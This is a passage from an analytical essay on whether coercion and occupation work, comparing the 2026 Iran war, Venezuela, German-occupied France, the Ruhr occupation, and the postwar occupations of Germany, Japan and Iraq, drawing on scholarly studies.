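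Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. If AI simply copies the military's existing procedures, he said, it can make the same mistake faster.

### Why the government held together

Pape predicted that the bombing would not bring down the Iranian government. In *The Air Power Illusion*, an essay from the war's opening days, he argues that no modern regime has fallen solely because of air attack. Governments collapse when insiders such as generals, security chiefs and senior officials desert the ruler. They take that risk only if they believe that the ruler can no longer protect them and that somebody else can.

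Bombing may weaken officials' confidence in the ruler, but a foreign air force cannot protect anyone who changes sides. An Iranian general who tried to hand the country's uranium to the United States might be shot by his own guards before any American could reach him. If the regime fell, he could face exile, prison or execution. His safest choice is therefore to help the regime survive. Pape adds that a foreign attack lets rulers present their own survival as the nation's, which makes dissent look like treason and gives the security services more power.

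He contrasts this with Russia in the First World War. Defeat on the ground broke up the Russian army, and armed soldiers turned against the government that had led them into disaster. The tsar then had nobody to enforce his rule. Air strikes on headquarters seldom break up an army in this way, and Iran had prepared for them. Its "Mosaic Defense" plan spread authority among many commanders so that others could take over when some were killed.

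Events in Iran have fitted Pape's prediction so far. The ruling group replaced Khamenei in eight days, chose the man Trump had rejected, and kept the Revolutionary Guards' support. But this does not prove that the bombing united them. The government had killed thousands of protesters in the weeks before the war, so officials who took part had reason to fear any new government even without the bombing.

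Disputes among the insiders are more informative than the regime's survival. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 21, 2026* (2026) describes a group of "realists," officials responsible for the economy, who warned that economic pressure could endanger the regime and appeared to advocate ending the war openly. Other top officials still refused to make concessions. Despite this division, the realists wanted to save the regime by changing its policy rather than desert it.

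### Military gains and bargaining leverage

Supporters of the war can accept Pape's account and still think the campaign was worthwhile. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, said in May that it had left Iran "a shadow of its former self." Pape does not deny that air power can destroy weapons and factories. An Iran with fewer warships is less able to threaten its neighbors, whoever governs it. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concludes that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI's help. That conclusion is fair about the attempt to change the regime, but too harsh about the campaign against the navy.

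The administration also claimed that force had made Iran negotiate. The best evidence for this is the June memorandum. Iran agreed in principle to dilute its uranium and was open to suspending enrichment for some years. But Davenport notes that Trump also made concessions. After demanding a permanent end to enrichment, he suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension. The memorandum also called for $300 billion to rebuild Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here’s what has happened between the US and Iran*.

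Turse (2026) argues in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* that the United States had only returned to the prewar position, with the strait open and no nuclear deal. The clause on uranium was some progress, but it depended on a final agreement that the two governments never reached.

Iran signed ten weeks after the heaviest bombing stopped. By then the blockade was restricting its trade, and the United States was offering to lift sanctions. The threat of more bombing may have helped, but the economic pressure and the offer of relief are at least as likely to have persuaded Iran to sign.

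Iran also had little reason to believe the attacks would stop if it complied. Davenport reports that Trump threatened to resume them if the talks failed, in apparent violation of the agreement he had just signed, and that Israel's prime minister said his country was not bound by it. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on December 6 that the Americans had betrayed every negotiation midway, "either by starting a war or by violating agreements." He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the United States had attacked during negotiations in February. In the same week as Araghchi's statement, Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

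The Institute for the Study of War found that the memorandum's failure had further weakened the Iranian realists who favored concessions. Schelling's problem of assurance affected who had influence in Tehran, because each broken truce made it harder to argue that concessions would bring peace.

Iran also had leverage, because closing the strait raised fuel prices around the world. The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November, when the Republicans lost control of Congress. According to O'Connor, Trump and Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the defeat. This resembles Mack's account of wars in which one side is fighting for survival while the other has many competing concerns. But the blockade was hurting Iran too, and its government could still decide that a settlement was safer than economic collapse.

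### The capture of Venezuela's president

Trump had his recent success in Venezuela in mind when he demanded a part in choosing Iran's leader. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid but left the rest of his government in place. The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Trump told Axios that he had to be involved in the Iranian appointment "like with Delcy." By early March, Rodríguez had cooperated with Washington under the threat of violence, according to Arab News' *Trump demands role in choosing next Iran leader, Khamenei’s son ‘unacceptable’* (2026).

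After removing the top leader in both Venezuela and Iran, the United States let Venezuelan officials keep their positions if they cooperated. In Iran, Trump urged the population to overthrow the remaining officials, then rejected their likely next leader before they had appointed him. Horowitz and Reiter found that demands for a change of leadership make coercion less likely to work, which suggests that Iran would resist more than Venezuela.

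Besides the offers, another difference was that Iran could retaliate if the United States continued the war. It had thousands of drones and missiles and could disrupt the world's oil supply. It had also prepared for years to keep fighting after losing its leaders. So even a more generous offer to Khamenei's colleagues might have failed.

Venezuela is also a poor precedent for overthrowing a regime, because most of the regime stayed. Washington had gained the cooperation of a government that still had officials, police and soldiers to carry out its orders. In early March that cooperation was only two months old, and it depended on a threat that the United States would have to keep credible.

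## German-occupied Western Europe, 1940 to 1944

Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and left most of the French state running. The United States did the same in Venezuela, but Germany gained far more from it. Over the next four years, the French government paid Germany more than the value of everything France had produced in 1939, while a small German staff supervised the French officials who raised the money.

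### Why industrial societies may be easier to exploit

The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can prevent most resistance in a rich country, and that a modern economy makes this easier. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism made such countries unprofitable to conquer, because the inhabitants would strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly, and the conqueror would have to spend heavily on suppressing uprisings.

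An industrial society is centralized, so a conqueror can reach most of the population by taking over its ministries, banks, railways and police. People who live in towns and work for large firms are also easier to watch. They soon go hungry if the occupier takes away their jobs and ration cards, whereas farmers can live for a while on what they produce.

Liberman studied the German occupations of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of Western Europe in the Second, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. As Brooks (1999) explains in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Liberman found that conquest did not pay well in Belgium during the First World War or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and blamed both failures on the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

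Liberman's calculations leave out the cost of winning the war and of fighting other countries that come to the victim's aid. Alex Danchev, reviewing the book in *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), thought this far too narrow because Hitler's conquests ended in Germany's defeat and dismemberment. That is a good objection to the idea that aggression pays, but Liberman's narrower measure is the right one for judging whether a victor can control what it has conquered.

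### What France paid

Under the armistice of June 22, 1940, German forces occupied northern and western France. A new French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in the town of Vichy, administered the southeast. It also set economic policy for both zones, although its laws needed German approval in the occupied one. In November 1942, German troops moved into the southeast as well.

Germany charged France far more for the occupation than its forces there cost. According to White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, the payments began at 400 million francs a day, more than the Germans could spend. They cut the rate to 300 million in May 1941, then raised it to 500 million after their setbacks in the Soviet Union.

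| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, White puts the total at 111 percent of French output in 1939, or 147 percent including what the Germans looted. By comparison, the reparations France paid after losing to Prussia in 1871 came to 25 percent of a year's output. The victors of the First World War demanded about 83 percent from Germany, which did not pay in full.

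The yearly shares are probably somewhat too high, because official statistics missed a black market that may have reached 15 to 20 percent of output. Even if it reached 20 percent, France would have paid about 30 percent of its output in 1941.

France was the largest of several foreign contributors to Germany's war effort. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark, which Germany treated differently for political reasons, delivered about a tenth.

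### How the French state did the work

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, a summary of an article by White and two other economists, fewer than 40,000 Germans, many of them overage or unfit for combat, administered France until the threat of an Allied invasion grew in 1943. That was about one German for every thousand inhabitants.

The figure of 40,000 leaves out the combat troops. INHA's *Nazi players and Institutions in the Context of the Spoliations in France* explains that German fighting units in France had a separate commander. Most of them left in 1941 for the Balkans and the Soviet Union, but by 1944 about a million soldiers were in France to resist an Allied landing. Few of them spent their time governing, but the French knew that Germany could use them against an uprising. The figure therefore fairly measures the staff Germany needed to run the country,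 but understates the force behind that staff.

The German military administration placed an office beside almost every French prefecture and subprefecture, the state's regional and district offices. Article 3 of the armistice required the French government to have its own administration carry out German orders. The Germans therefore did not have to learn how to collect French taxes or run French railways.

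The Banque de France, the central bank, made the payments by crediting francs to a German account, and the Germans used them to buy goods from French firms. An exchange rate that overvalued the German mark by at least 50 percent made those goods cheap. So much new money would have caused runaway inflation if Vichy had done nothing, and the Germans left Vichy to prevent it.

Vichy raised taxes and sold bonds to take the money it paid Germany back out of circulation. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Vichy created buyers for the bonds. Rationing and price controls left people with money they could not spend, so they deposited it in banks, which lent it to the government under official pressure. Short-term government bonds made up about a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 and 90 percent by the end of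 1943. Overall, taxes covered 30 percent of the payments to Germany, borrowing 36 percent and newly created money 34 percent.

The public had to consume less. Official rations for an adult fell from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to 1,200 at their lowest, although people who could afford the black market ate better.

The Germans also relied on French police. Very few members of the Gestapo, the Nazi political police, went to France, according to Chemins de mémoire's *German police and agents in Occupied France*. The SS, the Nazi organization that ran Germany's police, took control of policing from the German army in 1942. It worked with Vichy's police chief, René Bousquet, against the growing resistance, and French police helped round up Jews.

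Even the German offices depended on local staff. Few of the occupiers spoke French. Schirbock (2017) notes in *Translating Occupation* that the novelist Heinrich Böll, then a soldier with only basic French, became an official interpreter after barely passing the exam. German offices had French authorities advertise for civilian interpreters, drivers and cleaners, and charged the workers' wages to France. Schirbock cites an estimate that nearly 250,000 people worked on German construction sites and another half a million for other German authorities.

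### Why officials went along

Most French leaders thought the war was over. Pétain and his ministers expected Britain to surrender, and wanted France to have a respectable place in a Europe run from Berlin. The governor of the Banque de France, Yves Bréart de Boisanger, later said that he would soon have demanded an end to the payments to Germany if he had looked at them purely as a banker. He accepted them because he believed France and Germany had to be reconciled.

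Officials also feared direct German rule, which Yves Bouthillier, Vichy's first finance minister, believed would be a greater burden than a cooperative French government. Germany still held nearly a million French prisoners of war in 1941, and until late 1942 it could threaten to occupy the rest of the country. This coercion worked even though Germany offered little assurance, since Hitler refused to discuss a peace treaty until the war ended.

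Civil servants also normally obeyed their government. The French parliament had voted 569 to 80 to give Pétain full powers, so officials who carried out Vichy's orders were obeying a government their own parliament had empowered. The Germans protected this advantage by keeping French fascists out of power, because fascist rule would have alienated people who were otherwise willing to put up with the occupation.

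Firms and workers often earned an income by cooperating. The exchange rate encouraged producers to sell to Germany, and German employers in France paid more than French firms could legally offer. By 1943, half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort.

German control was still far from complete. Scherner and White cite an estimate that 20 to 25 percent of Dutch farm production was clandestine. Food was easier to hide than steel or bank deposits, which fits Liberman's view that industry makes a society easy to exploit. But hidden production did little to impede the Germans, who could get most of what they wanted from firms and banks.

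### The Ruhr in 1923

France had itself tried to exploit an industrial region in 1923, after Germany fell behind on its reparations. On January 11, five French divisions and one Belgian division entered the Ruhr, the center of German coal and steel production, to protect engineers sent to supervise the mines (TheCollector, *French & Belgian Occupation of the Ruhr*).

Miners, railway workers and officials resisted passively by refusing to work for the occupiers, and the German government printed money to support them, which worsened an already severe inflation. Spartacus Educational's *Ruhr Occupation* reports that the French brought in their own workers to run the mines and arrested resistance leaders. They also sent more troops and enlarged the occupied area, according to the historian Melvyn Leffler, in a passage in Perlego's *occupation of the ruhr*. France was now paying for soldiers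 and miners to obtain coal it had expected Germans to deliver.

The German government could not afford the campaign for long and called it off in September. Industrialists then agreed to resume deliveries, and the occupation became profitable. French and Belgian troops left in August 1925, after a new agreement on reparations.

Liberman concludes that the French occupation of the Ruhr failed at first because it was not ruthless enough. It was certainly milder than German rule in the 1940s, although *Occupying Germanys industrial base* puts the number of deaths at 130. But ruthlessness alone does not explain why the two occupations had different results, because the defeated governments also told their people to do different things. Berlin paid Germans to refuse to work, while Vichy organized French production for Germany. Vichy cooperated partly because it feared Nazi brutality, but its leaders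 also believed that Germany had won the war and hoped to benefit.

### How far the French case can be generalized

Brooks objects that Liberman studied only places where a conqueror had enough control to attempt exploitation. A population that fights hard is difficult to conquer, so it is less likely to appear among his cases. France may have been easy to occupy for some of the same reasons it was easy to defeat. If Germany had invaded Britain, it might have faced much more resistance.

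Brooks also doubts Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. Eastern Europeans rarely rebelled, but the Soviet Union kept a large army there and subsidized the region's economies. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidies at $17 billion a year. Brooks also argues that changes in how advanced economies produce goods have made conquering them less rewarding since the Second World War.

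The occupation of France was also short, and Germany was using up resources that could not have lasted indefinitely. French output shrank, and Vichy covered 70 percent of the payments by borrowing and creating money. Some of the decline came from the war itself. Liberman attributes the fall in output to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance. A peacetime occupier might have been able to import more raw materials, and would probably have demanded less. Four years of wartime exploitation are therefore weak evidence of how much Germany could have extracted over twenty years.

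The course of the war also affected how the French responded to occupation. Collaboration had seemed sensible while Germany looked certain to win, but by early 1943 Germany had lost at Stalingrad and needed more foreign labor. Vichy had first tried to meet this demand by sending three workers for each prisoner of war released. In February 1943 it introduced compulsory labor service, and many young men joined the resistance instead of going to Germany. Because the labor draft and the change in Germany's fortunes came at almost the same time, it is hard to know how much each contributed to resistance.

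Growing resistance did not make the occupation unprofitable. France's payments to Germany reached their highest share of French output in 1943 and ended because Allied armies drove the Germans out. Liberman wrote that if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not come, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today." That is speculation, but the French record contains no sign that the resistance was about to expel the Germans by itself.

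The gap between military victory and control varies. It was small in France because, after defeating the French army, Germany found an intact and competent government that was willing to work for it, so it did not have to build one.

Many states would not use the methods that helped Germany keep occupied Western Europe cooperative. Germany held prisoners as leverage, conscripted workers, let the population go hungry, and deported Jews and members of the resistance. Liberman expects conquerors who face moral or international constraints to meet "massive popular opposition." But the Western Allies met little resistance in Germany after 1945, even though they did not rule as the Nazis had, so brutality cannot be the only way to control an industrial society.

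## The occupations of Germany, Japan and Iraq

After Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, no American soldier died fighting armed resistance in either country, and within ten years both were American allies. In 2003 the United States set out to remake Iraq as well, but by the end of 2007 about 3,900 of its troops had died there, most of them killed by insurgents.

### Why most occupations fail

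The successful occupations of Germany and Japan were exceptions. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 occupations that began between 1815 and 1982, and judged that 7 succeeded, 4 had mixed results and 13 failed. He defines an occupation as the temporary control of a territory by a state that claims no permanent right to it. This definition excludes colonies and annexations, as well as German rule in France during the Second World War, because Germany meant to keep control of France.

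Edelstein defines an occupation as successful if the occupier achieves enough of its goals to justify the money, lives and opportunities it gave up, and if its interests stay secure long after it leaves. This definition measures success by the occupier's own goals, so the Soviet occupation of North Korea counts as a success because it created a lasting communist ally.

Edelstein argues that three conditions make an occupation more likely to succeed. The first is that the population sees a need for it, usually because war has wrecked the country and people want help rebuilding. The second is that the occupier and the population fear the same outside enemy. The third is that people believe the occupier's promise to leave and hand power to an independent local government.

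| Condition | Successes | Mixed results | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population saw a need for help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Need for help was mixed | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population saw no need for help | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Shared outside threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared outside threat | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Promise to leave was believable | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Promise was partly believable | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise was not believable | 0 | 2 | 10 |

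A shared outside threat has the strongest association with success, but all seven occupations that had one came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. The effect of fearing the Soviet Union is therefore hard to separate from the effects of total defeat or American wealth. Edelstein also accepts that the conditions can result from success, since people are more likely to think an occupation necessary when it is going well.

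Austria allows a closer comparison because the Soviet Union occupied the east from 1945 to 1955 while the Western powers occupied the west. Both halves needed help to rebuild. Edelstein rates the western occupation a success and the Soviet one a failure, because Austria became a neutral democracy and its voters rejected communism. Western troops offered protection from the Soviet Union, which Soviet troops could not. But the Soviet Union was also taking reparations, which would have made its occupation unpopular anyway.

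### The occupier's dilemma

Rebuilding a country's politics takes years, but the longer foreign troops stay, the more the population resents them and the more people in the occupying country want them home. A struggling occupier can leave before it has achieved its goals or stay at a rising cost, and Edelstein considers both outcomes failures.

Britain invaded Egypt in 1882 expecting a short occupation. By one count, its government said it intended to leave nearly 120 times in the next 25 years, but the last British forces didn't leave until the 1950s. By then the occupation had strengthened the Egyptian nationalism that Britain was trying to contain. The United States left Cuba in 1902, after occupying it for less than four years, and had to send troops back in 1906 to restore order.

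An occupier's promise to leave is a form of assurance, and for the reasons Schelling gave, it is hard to make believable. An occupier in firm control faces few consequences if it misses its deadline. If people believe the deadline, armed groups can wait for the occupier to leave. Edelstein prefers handing over power step by step in return for cooperation. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, giving Italians more control of the south while the war continued in the north.

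### Germany and Japan after 1945

The table compares the two postwar occupations with the one in Iraq. The troop ratios for Germany and Japan come from *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The aid figures come from *U.S. Occupation Assistance* (Serafino, Tarnoff and Nanto, 2006), written for Congress, and its 2008 update.

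| | Western Germany | Japan | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Unconditional | Unconditional | None |
| National government | Ceased to exist | Stayed and took orders | Collapsed |
| Shared outside threat | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | None that most Iraqis and Americans agreed on |
| Soldiers per thousand inhabitants at the start | About 100 in the American zone | About 5 | About 6 |
| Purge of officials | Extensive, abandoned by 1949 | About 200,000 people barred from office | Top four tiers of the ruling party, later relaxed |
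| American aid | $29.3 billion, 1946–52 (2005 dollars) | $15.2 billion, 1946–52 (2005 dollars) | $35.7 billion, 2003–06 |

Japan's government kept working after it surrendered. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio, and General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation, sent his orders through Japanese ministries. The Americans had little choice, because few of them knew the language or how the country was run. MacArthur kept the emperor as a symbolic head of state, which Edelstein thinks reduced opposition. As in France in 1940, the defeated government directed its own officials to obey the victor.

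Germany had no such government left. American officers removed Nazis from important positions and ruled their zone directly until they had trained other Germans to take over. An intact national government was therefore useful but not essential. The Americans did have far more soldiers per inhabitant in Germany, but these were the troops who had just invaded, and most of them soon went home.

American officials also began planning for postwar Japan in 1942, three years before the surrender, according to *A Separate Peace?* (Barnes, 2020). Universities such as Yale trained officers in the languages and history of Germany and Japan. Planning for Iraq began less than a year and a half before the invasion, and rival departments withheld information from one another.

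Fear of the Soviet Union made the occupations of Germany and Japan easier to accept. John McCloy, who ran the American occupation of West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, which was surrounded by Soviet-held territory, while Germans farther away were more willing to criticize them. Japan's prime minister, Yoshida Shigeru, disliked some American reforms but was grateful that MacArthur had kept Soviet troops out of the northern island of Hokkaido.

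But Japan was already peaceful before the Cold War began in earnest. After 1947, when Washington began treating Japan mainly as a partner against the Soviet Union, many Japanese who had welcomed the American democratic reforms became disillusioned. The Soviet threat therefore better explains why the United States stayed and why Japan became its ally than why the Japanese did not fight the occupation in 1945.

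The amount of American aid explains even less of the difference in outcomes. Japan paid twice as much toward the costs of the occupation as it received in American aid. Serafino and colleagues put aid to Iraq at $35.7 billion by 2006, about seven times as much per person as Japan had received. More than $15 billion of that went to Iraqi security forces, because insurgents were attacking the country and sabotaging its reconstruction.

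### How the Iraqi state came apart

In February 2003, a month before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take "something on the order of several hundred thousand" troops. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that it was "not logical" that the occupation would take as many troops as winning the war. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called the estimate "wildly off the mark."

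Rumsfeld replied as if the two tasks were alike. To defeat the Iraqi army, American forces had to find and destroy its main units, and they could drive past most towns on the way to Baghdad. Holding the country required them to guard ministries, power stations, arms depots and borders at once, and to protect people in every town where Iraqi police had stopped working.

Baghdad fell on April 9. The police disappeared, and crowds looted ministries, hospitals and the national museum while American troops, who had few orders to intervene, mostly looked on. Many officials had no office or files to return to. Looters also emptied unguarded arms depots, and some of the explosives were later used in roadside bombs.

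In Iraq, nobody had surrendered, and Saddam Hussein was in hiding until December. Barnes points out that this made working with the Americans risky. They had left quickly after the 1991 war, and if they did so again, the old regime might return and punish anyone who had helped them. The Japanese had no such reason to wait before cooperating, because their own leaders had told them the war was over.

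L. Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, arrived on May 12 to run the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. According to RAND, he held full executive, legislative and judicial power and could direct every Iraqi official. He dismissed many of these officials within two weeks.

Bremer's first order, on May 16, banned members of the top four tiers of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed any full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, hospitals, universities and other public bodies. Bremer wrote that he was aiming at loyalists who had been active in Saddam's repression. But many Iraqis had joined the party to advance their careers, and the order applied to people based on their rank, regardless of what they had done.

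The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, concluded that the early decisions on purging Baath Party members did significant and lasting harm, and that limiting the purge to the party's top three tiers could have been far less damaging. About 10,000 people left office in the first three months. RAND researchers noted that this was fewer than the number of senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American president. But a new president has replacements ready. General Michael Walker, then head of Britain's armed forces, told the inquiry that Iraq had lost "a complete layer of administrative competence."

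On May 23 Bremer signed a second order, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities*, which abolished the army, the defense ministry and the intelligence services. Several hundred thousand men lost their jobs. The order provided for payments, but the Americans announced monthly stipends only in late June, after former soldiers had protested in Baghdad.

Bremer's defenders say he abolished an army that no longer existed, since its conscripts had gone home and looters had stripped its barracks. Recalling it might also have turned the Shiite majority and the Kurds against the occupation, because Saddam had used it to massacre both. Yet American officers had been planning to bring units back to guard sites and help with reconstruction until the order ruled that out. In *US Blunders in Iraq*, the political scientist James Pfiffner argues that President Bush's advisers might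 have hesitated over both orders if they had heeded the CIA's predictions about Iraq after Saddam.

Disbanding an army does not always cause an insurgency. The Allies also abolished the German and Japanese armed forces, which were much larger than Iraq's. The Japanese government demobilized its own troops on the emperor's orders, and the Allies held millions of German soldiers as prisoners and released them gradually. Iraqi soldiers, by contrast, went home with their weapons to a country with few jobs and hardly any police.

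The purge also became harder to control. In November 2003 Bremer's authority handed it to the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians the Americans had appointed. The council's purge commission canceled all the exemptions the Americans had granted and extended the ban to other parts of public life. According to the Iraq Inquiry, General Raymond Odierno, who commanded a division north of Baghdad, warned that his soldiers were being killed because decisions made in the capital alienated local people. Terrill, who studied the policy for the US Army War College, found that many American officials saw the problem but had difficulty softening the purge. They began readmitting some senior Baathists to the security forces in April 2004, after the insurgency had spread.

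### The insurgency, 2003 to 2007

Attacks on American troops began within weeks of the fall of Baghdad. In August 2003 a truck bomb destroyed the United Nations headquarters there and killed its chief envoy. By the following spring the Americans were fighting Sunni insurgents in Fallujah and a Shiite militia in Baghdad and the south. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, the insurgency was centered among Sunni Arabs, who had generally supported Saddam's government and benefited from it.

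The occupation formally ended on June 28, 2004, when Bremer returned sovereignty to an Iraqi government, but about 150,000 foreign troops stayed. Most Sunnis boycotted the first election, in January 2005, and so had little say in the new constitution. In February 2006 insurgents blew up a Shiite shrine in Samarra. Shiite militias, some working inside the new police force, retaliated against Sunnis, and a civil war began alongside the insurgency. The United Nations counted more than 34,000 civilians killed that year.

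In 2007 President Bush sent about 30,000 more troops and moved many of them into small bases in Baghdad neighborhoods. Violence fell sharply in the second half of the year. During the same period, special operations forces were raiding insurgent networks, and many Sunni tribes had sided with the Americans against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. Sectarian killing had already separated Sunnis and Shiites in much of Baghdad, which left fewer people for the militias to drive out. It is difficult to say how much each factor contributed. By then the Americans were paying tens of thousands of Sunnis, including former insurgents, to guard their own districts, four years after dismissing men with similar skills.

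When Edelstein published his article in the summer of 2004, he was pessimistic about the occupation of Iraq. He thought that many Iraqis had never considered it necessary, that the main threats to the country were internal, and that Iraqis doubted American promises of independence. Events over the next three years supported his forecast. American troops left in 2011 and returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State, much as American troops had earlier returned to Cuba.

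### Would more troops have been enough?

Dobbins and colleagues found that American forces suffered most in postwar operations with few troops relative to the population. *A Formula for Iraq*, a summary of their work in The Wilson Quarterly, puts the coalition's force in Iraq at about 151,000 troops. Matching NATO's ratio in Kosovo, 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, would have required around 500,000. Bremer saw a draft of the study before he left for Baghdad and worried that the coalition had less than half the troops it needed.

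More troops could have stopped much of the looting and guarded the arms depots. But Japan was peaceful with about 5 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, slightly fewer than Iraq had. Dobbins and colleagues attribute this to the cooperation of Japan's existing authorities, its homogeneous population and the scale of its defeat. Japanese police kept order in place of American soldiers. Shinseki's estimate was reasonable for a country whose police and army had vanished, but the Americans also increased the number of troops Iraq needed by dismissing Iraqis who might have done some of the work.

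The extent of wartime destruction is another possible explanation. *No Half Measures Power Vacuums and Military Occupations*, a dissertation, argues that an occupier avoids a power vacuum only if it has first inflicted heavy economic damage, which pacifies the population and discredits the old regime. Dobbins and colleagues likewise suggest that a quick and relatively bloodless victory can make the aftermath harder. But the French state cooperated with Germany after far less destruction than Japan suffered. In both countries, the government accepted defeat and told its officials to keep working.

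### State capacity and ethnic division

Germany and Japan were industrial countries with experienced civil services. Japan's parliament dated from the late nineteenth century, and all men gained the vote in 1925. Barnes cites the political scientist Chalmers Johnson, who argued that Japan's postwar stability and prosperity owed much to these older institutions. Iraq had little experience of democracy, and long wars and international sanctions had worn down its economy.

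Two months before the invasion, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Occupation of Iraq?* (2003) drew lawmakers' attention to these differences. Its list of relevant factors included whether the population was homogeneous and able to manage its own affairs, whether it accepted American goals, and whether other countries thought the occupation legitimate.

Dobbins and colleagues doubt that development or homogeneity was decisive, because democracy made some progress in Bosnia and Kosovo despite intense ethnic hatred. They attribute the difference to effort, noting that the United States and its allies put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops per person into Kosovo as into Afghanistan. But they had only seven cases, and Japan does not fit the pattern well, since it received less aid per person than Haiti. It seems more likely that outside effort can partly make up for a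 weak state, and that an occupier needs less of it where the state is strong.

State capacity also depended partly on what happened during the occupation. Iraq had a large bureaucracy and army in March 2003, but lost much of both through looting and Bremer's orders.

Ethnic and religious division made Iraq harder to govern, though it did not make civil war inevitable. In Edelstein's data, five of the six occupations that faced an internal threat failed. In Iraq, a policy that won over one group could alienate another. Keeping the army would have reassured many Sunnis and frightened Shiites and Kurds, while abolishing it did the reverse. MacArthur faced no comparable choice when he kept the emperor, whom most Japanese accepted.

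### What cooperation costs local leaders

Local leaders who give an occupier what it wants may lose their positions, or their lives, once it leaves. Marcum (2015), in the University of Maryland dissertation *To Dictate the Peace*, calls this the cost of compliance and tests its importance on 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003. For example, Chile occupied Peru in 1881 and arrested a president who would not sign away territory. Miguel Iglesias agreed to Chile's terms, but in 1885 he lost a civil war to a general who had accused him of betraying Peru and who then left the agreement in place.

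Marcum distinguishes three ways an occupier can handle such leaders. It can dominate them by making the main decisions itself. It can accommodate them by offering concessions and leaving them considerable freedom. Or it can dictate to them by setting a demand, making them choose whether to comply, and rewarding or punishing them accordingly. Dictating reveals which leaders are willing to comply even when it hurts them, so the occupier can replace the others.

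Occupiers that dictated had an estimated 61 percent chance of success, compared with 28 percent for the rest. The chance was 17 percent with an insurgency and 45 percent without one. Occupiers that coerced civilians also had a lower chance of success, 33 percent compared with 50 percent for those that did not. Long occupations did slightly worse than short ones, which is consistent with Edelstein's dilemma.

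Marcum found no clear evidence that an outside threat helps an occupation succeed. This does not refute Edelstein, because the two studies define threat, occupation and success differently. Marcum counts any rival that worried the occupier as a threat, whether or not the occupied population feared it too. Marcum also includes wartime occupations, such as those carried out by Germany, and judges success on the day the occupation ends, while Edelstein considers what happened afterward.

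Dictating to local leaders may be less effective than it appears. An occupier can make demands of them only if they are able to carry them out, so the strategy may be most common where success was already likely. The data also cannot settle the argument over troop numbers, because they record the size of the occupier's whole military rather than the force it sent.

Japan is Marcum's main example of dictating. The cabinet did not want to reduce the emperor's authority, so in February 1946 MacArthur's staff wrote a new constitution in about a week and presented it to the ministers, warning that MacArthur would take it directly to the public if the cabinet refused. The ministers gave in, and their government was able to put the constitution into effect. In Iraq, Bremer had no such cabinet to pressure. The members of his Governing Council owed their seats to the Americans, and few of them could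 have made Sunni insurgents stop fighting.

### Regime change since 1816

Iraq's troubles were fairly typical of countries where foreigners have overthrown the ruler. Alexander Downes counts 120 leaders removed this way between 1816 and 2011, according to the encyclopedia article *Regime change*. *Catastrophic Success*, the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies' summary of his 2021 book, reports that regime change makes civil war more likely and makes the new leader more likely to lose power violently. Regime change also does not reduce the risk of conflict between the target and the state that intervened.

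Countries that attract foreign intervention may already be unstable, which could produce the same pattern. Downes tries to allow for this by comparing targets with similar countries whose governments no foreign power overthrew, and successful overthrow attempts with failed ones. These comparisons make his conclusion more credible, though they cannot account for every difference between the countries.

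The Cato Institute's *Catastrophic Success* describes two ways regime change can lead to violence. The target's army may disintegrate, leaving armed men whom nobody commands. The new government also has to answer to a foreign power, whose wishes may conflict with those of its own people. Its leader risks revolt at home by obeying that power but may lose foreign protection by refusing.

Germany and Japan show that neither danger has to end in war. A Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of Downes's book describes both as successful regime changes, though at great cost. The German and Japanese armies were gone, but the victors had enough control to stop former soldiers from organizing. The new leaders also wanted much of what Washington wanted, including protection from the Soviet Union.

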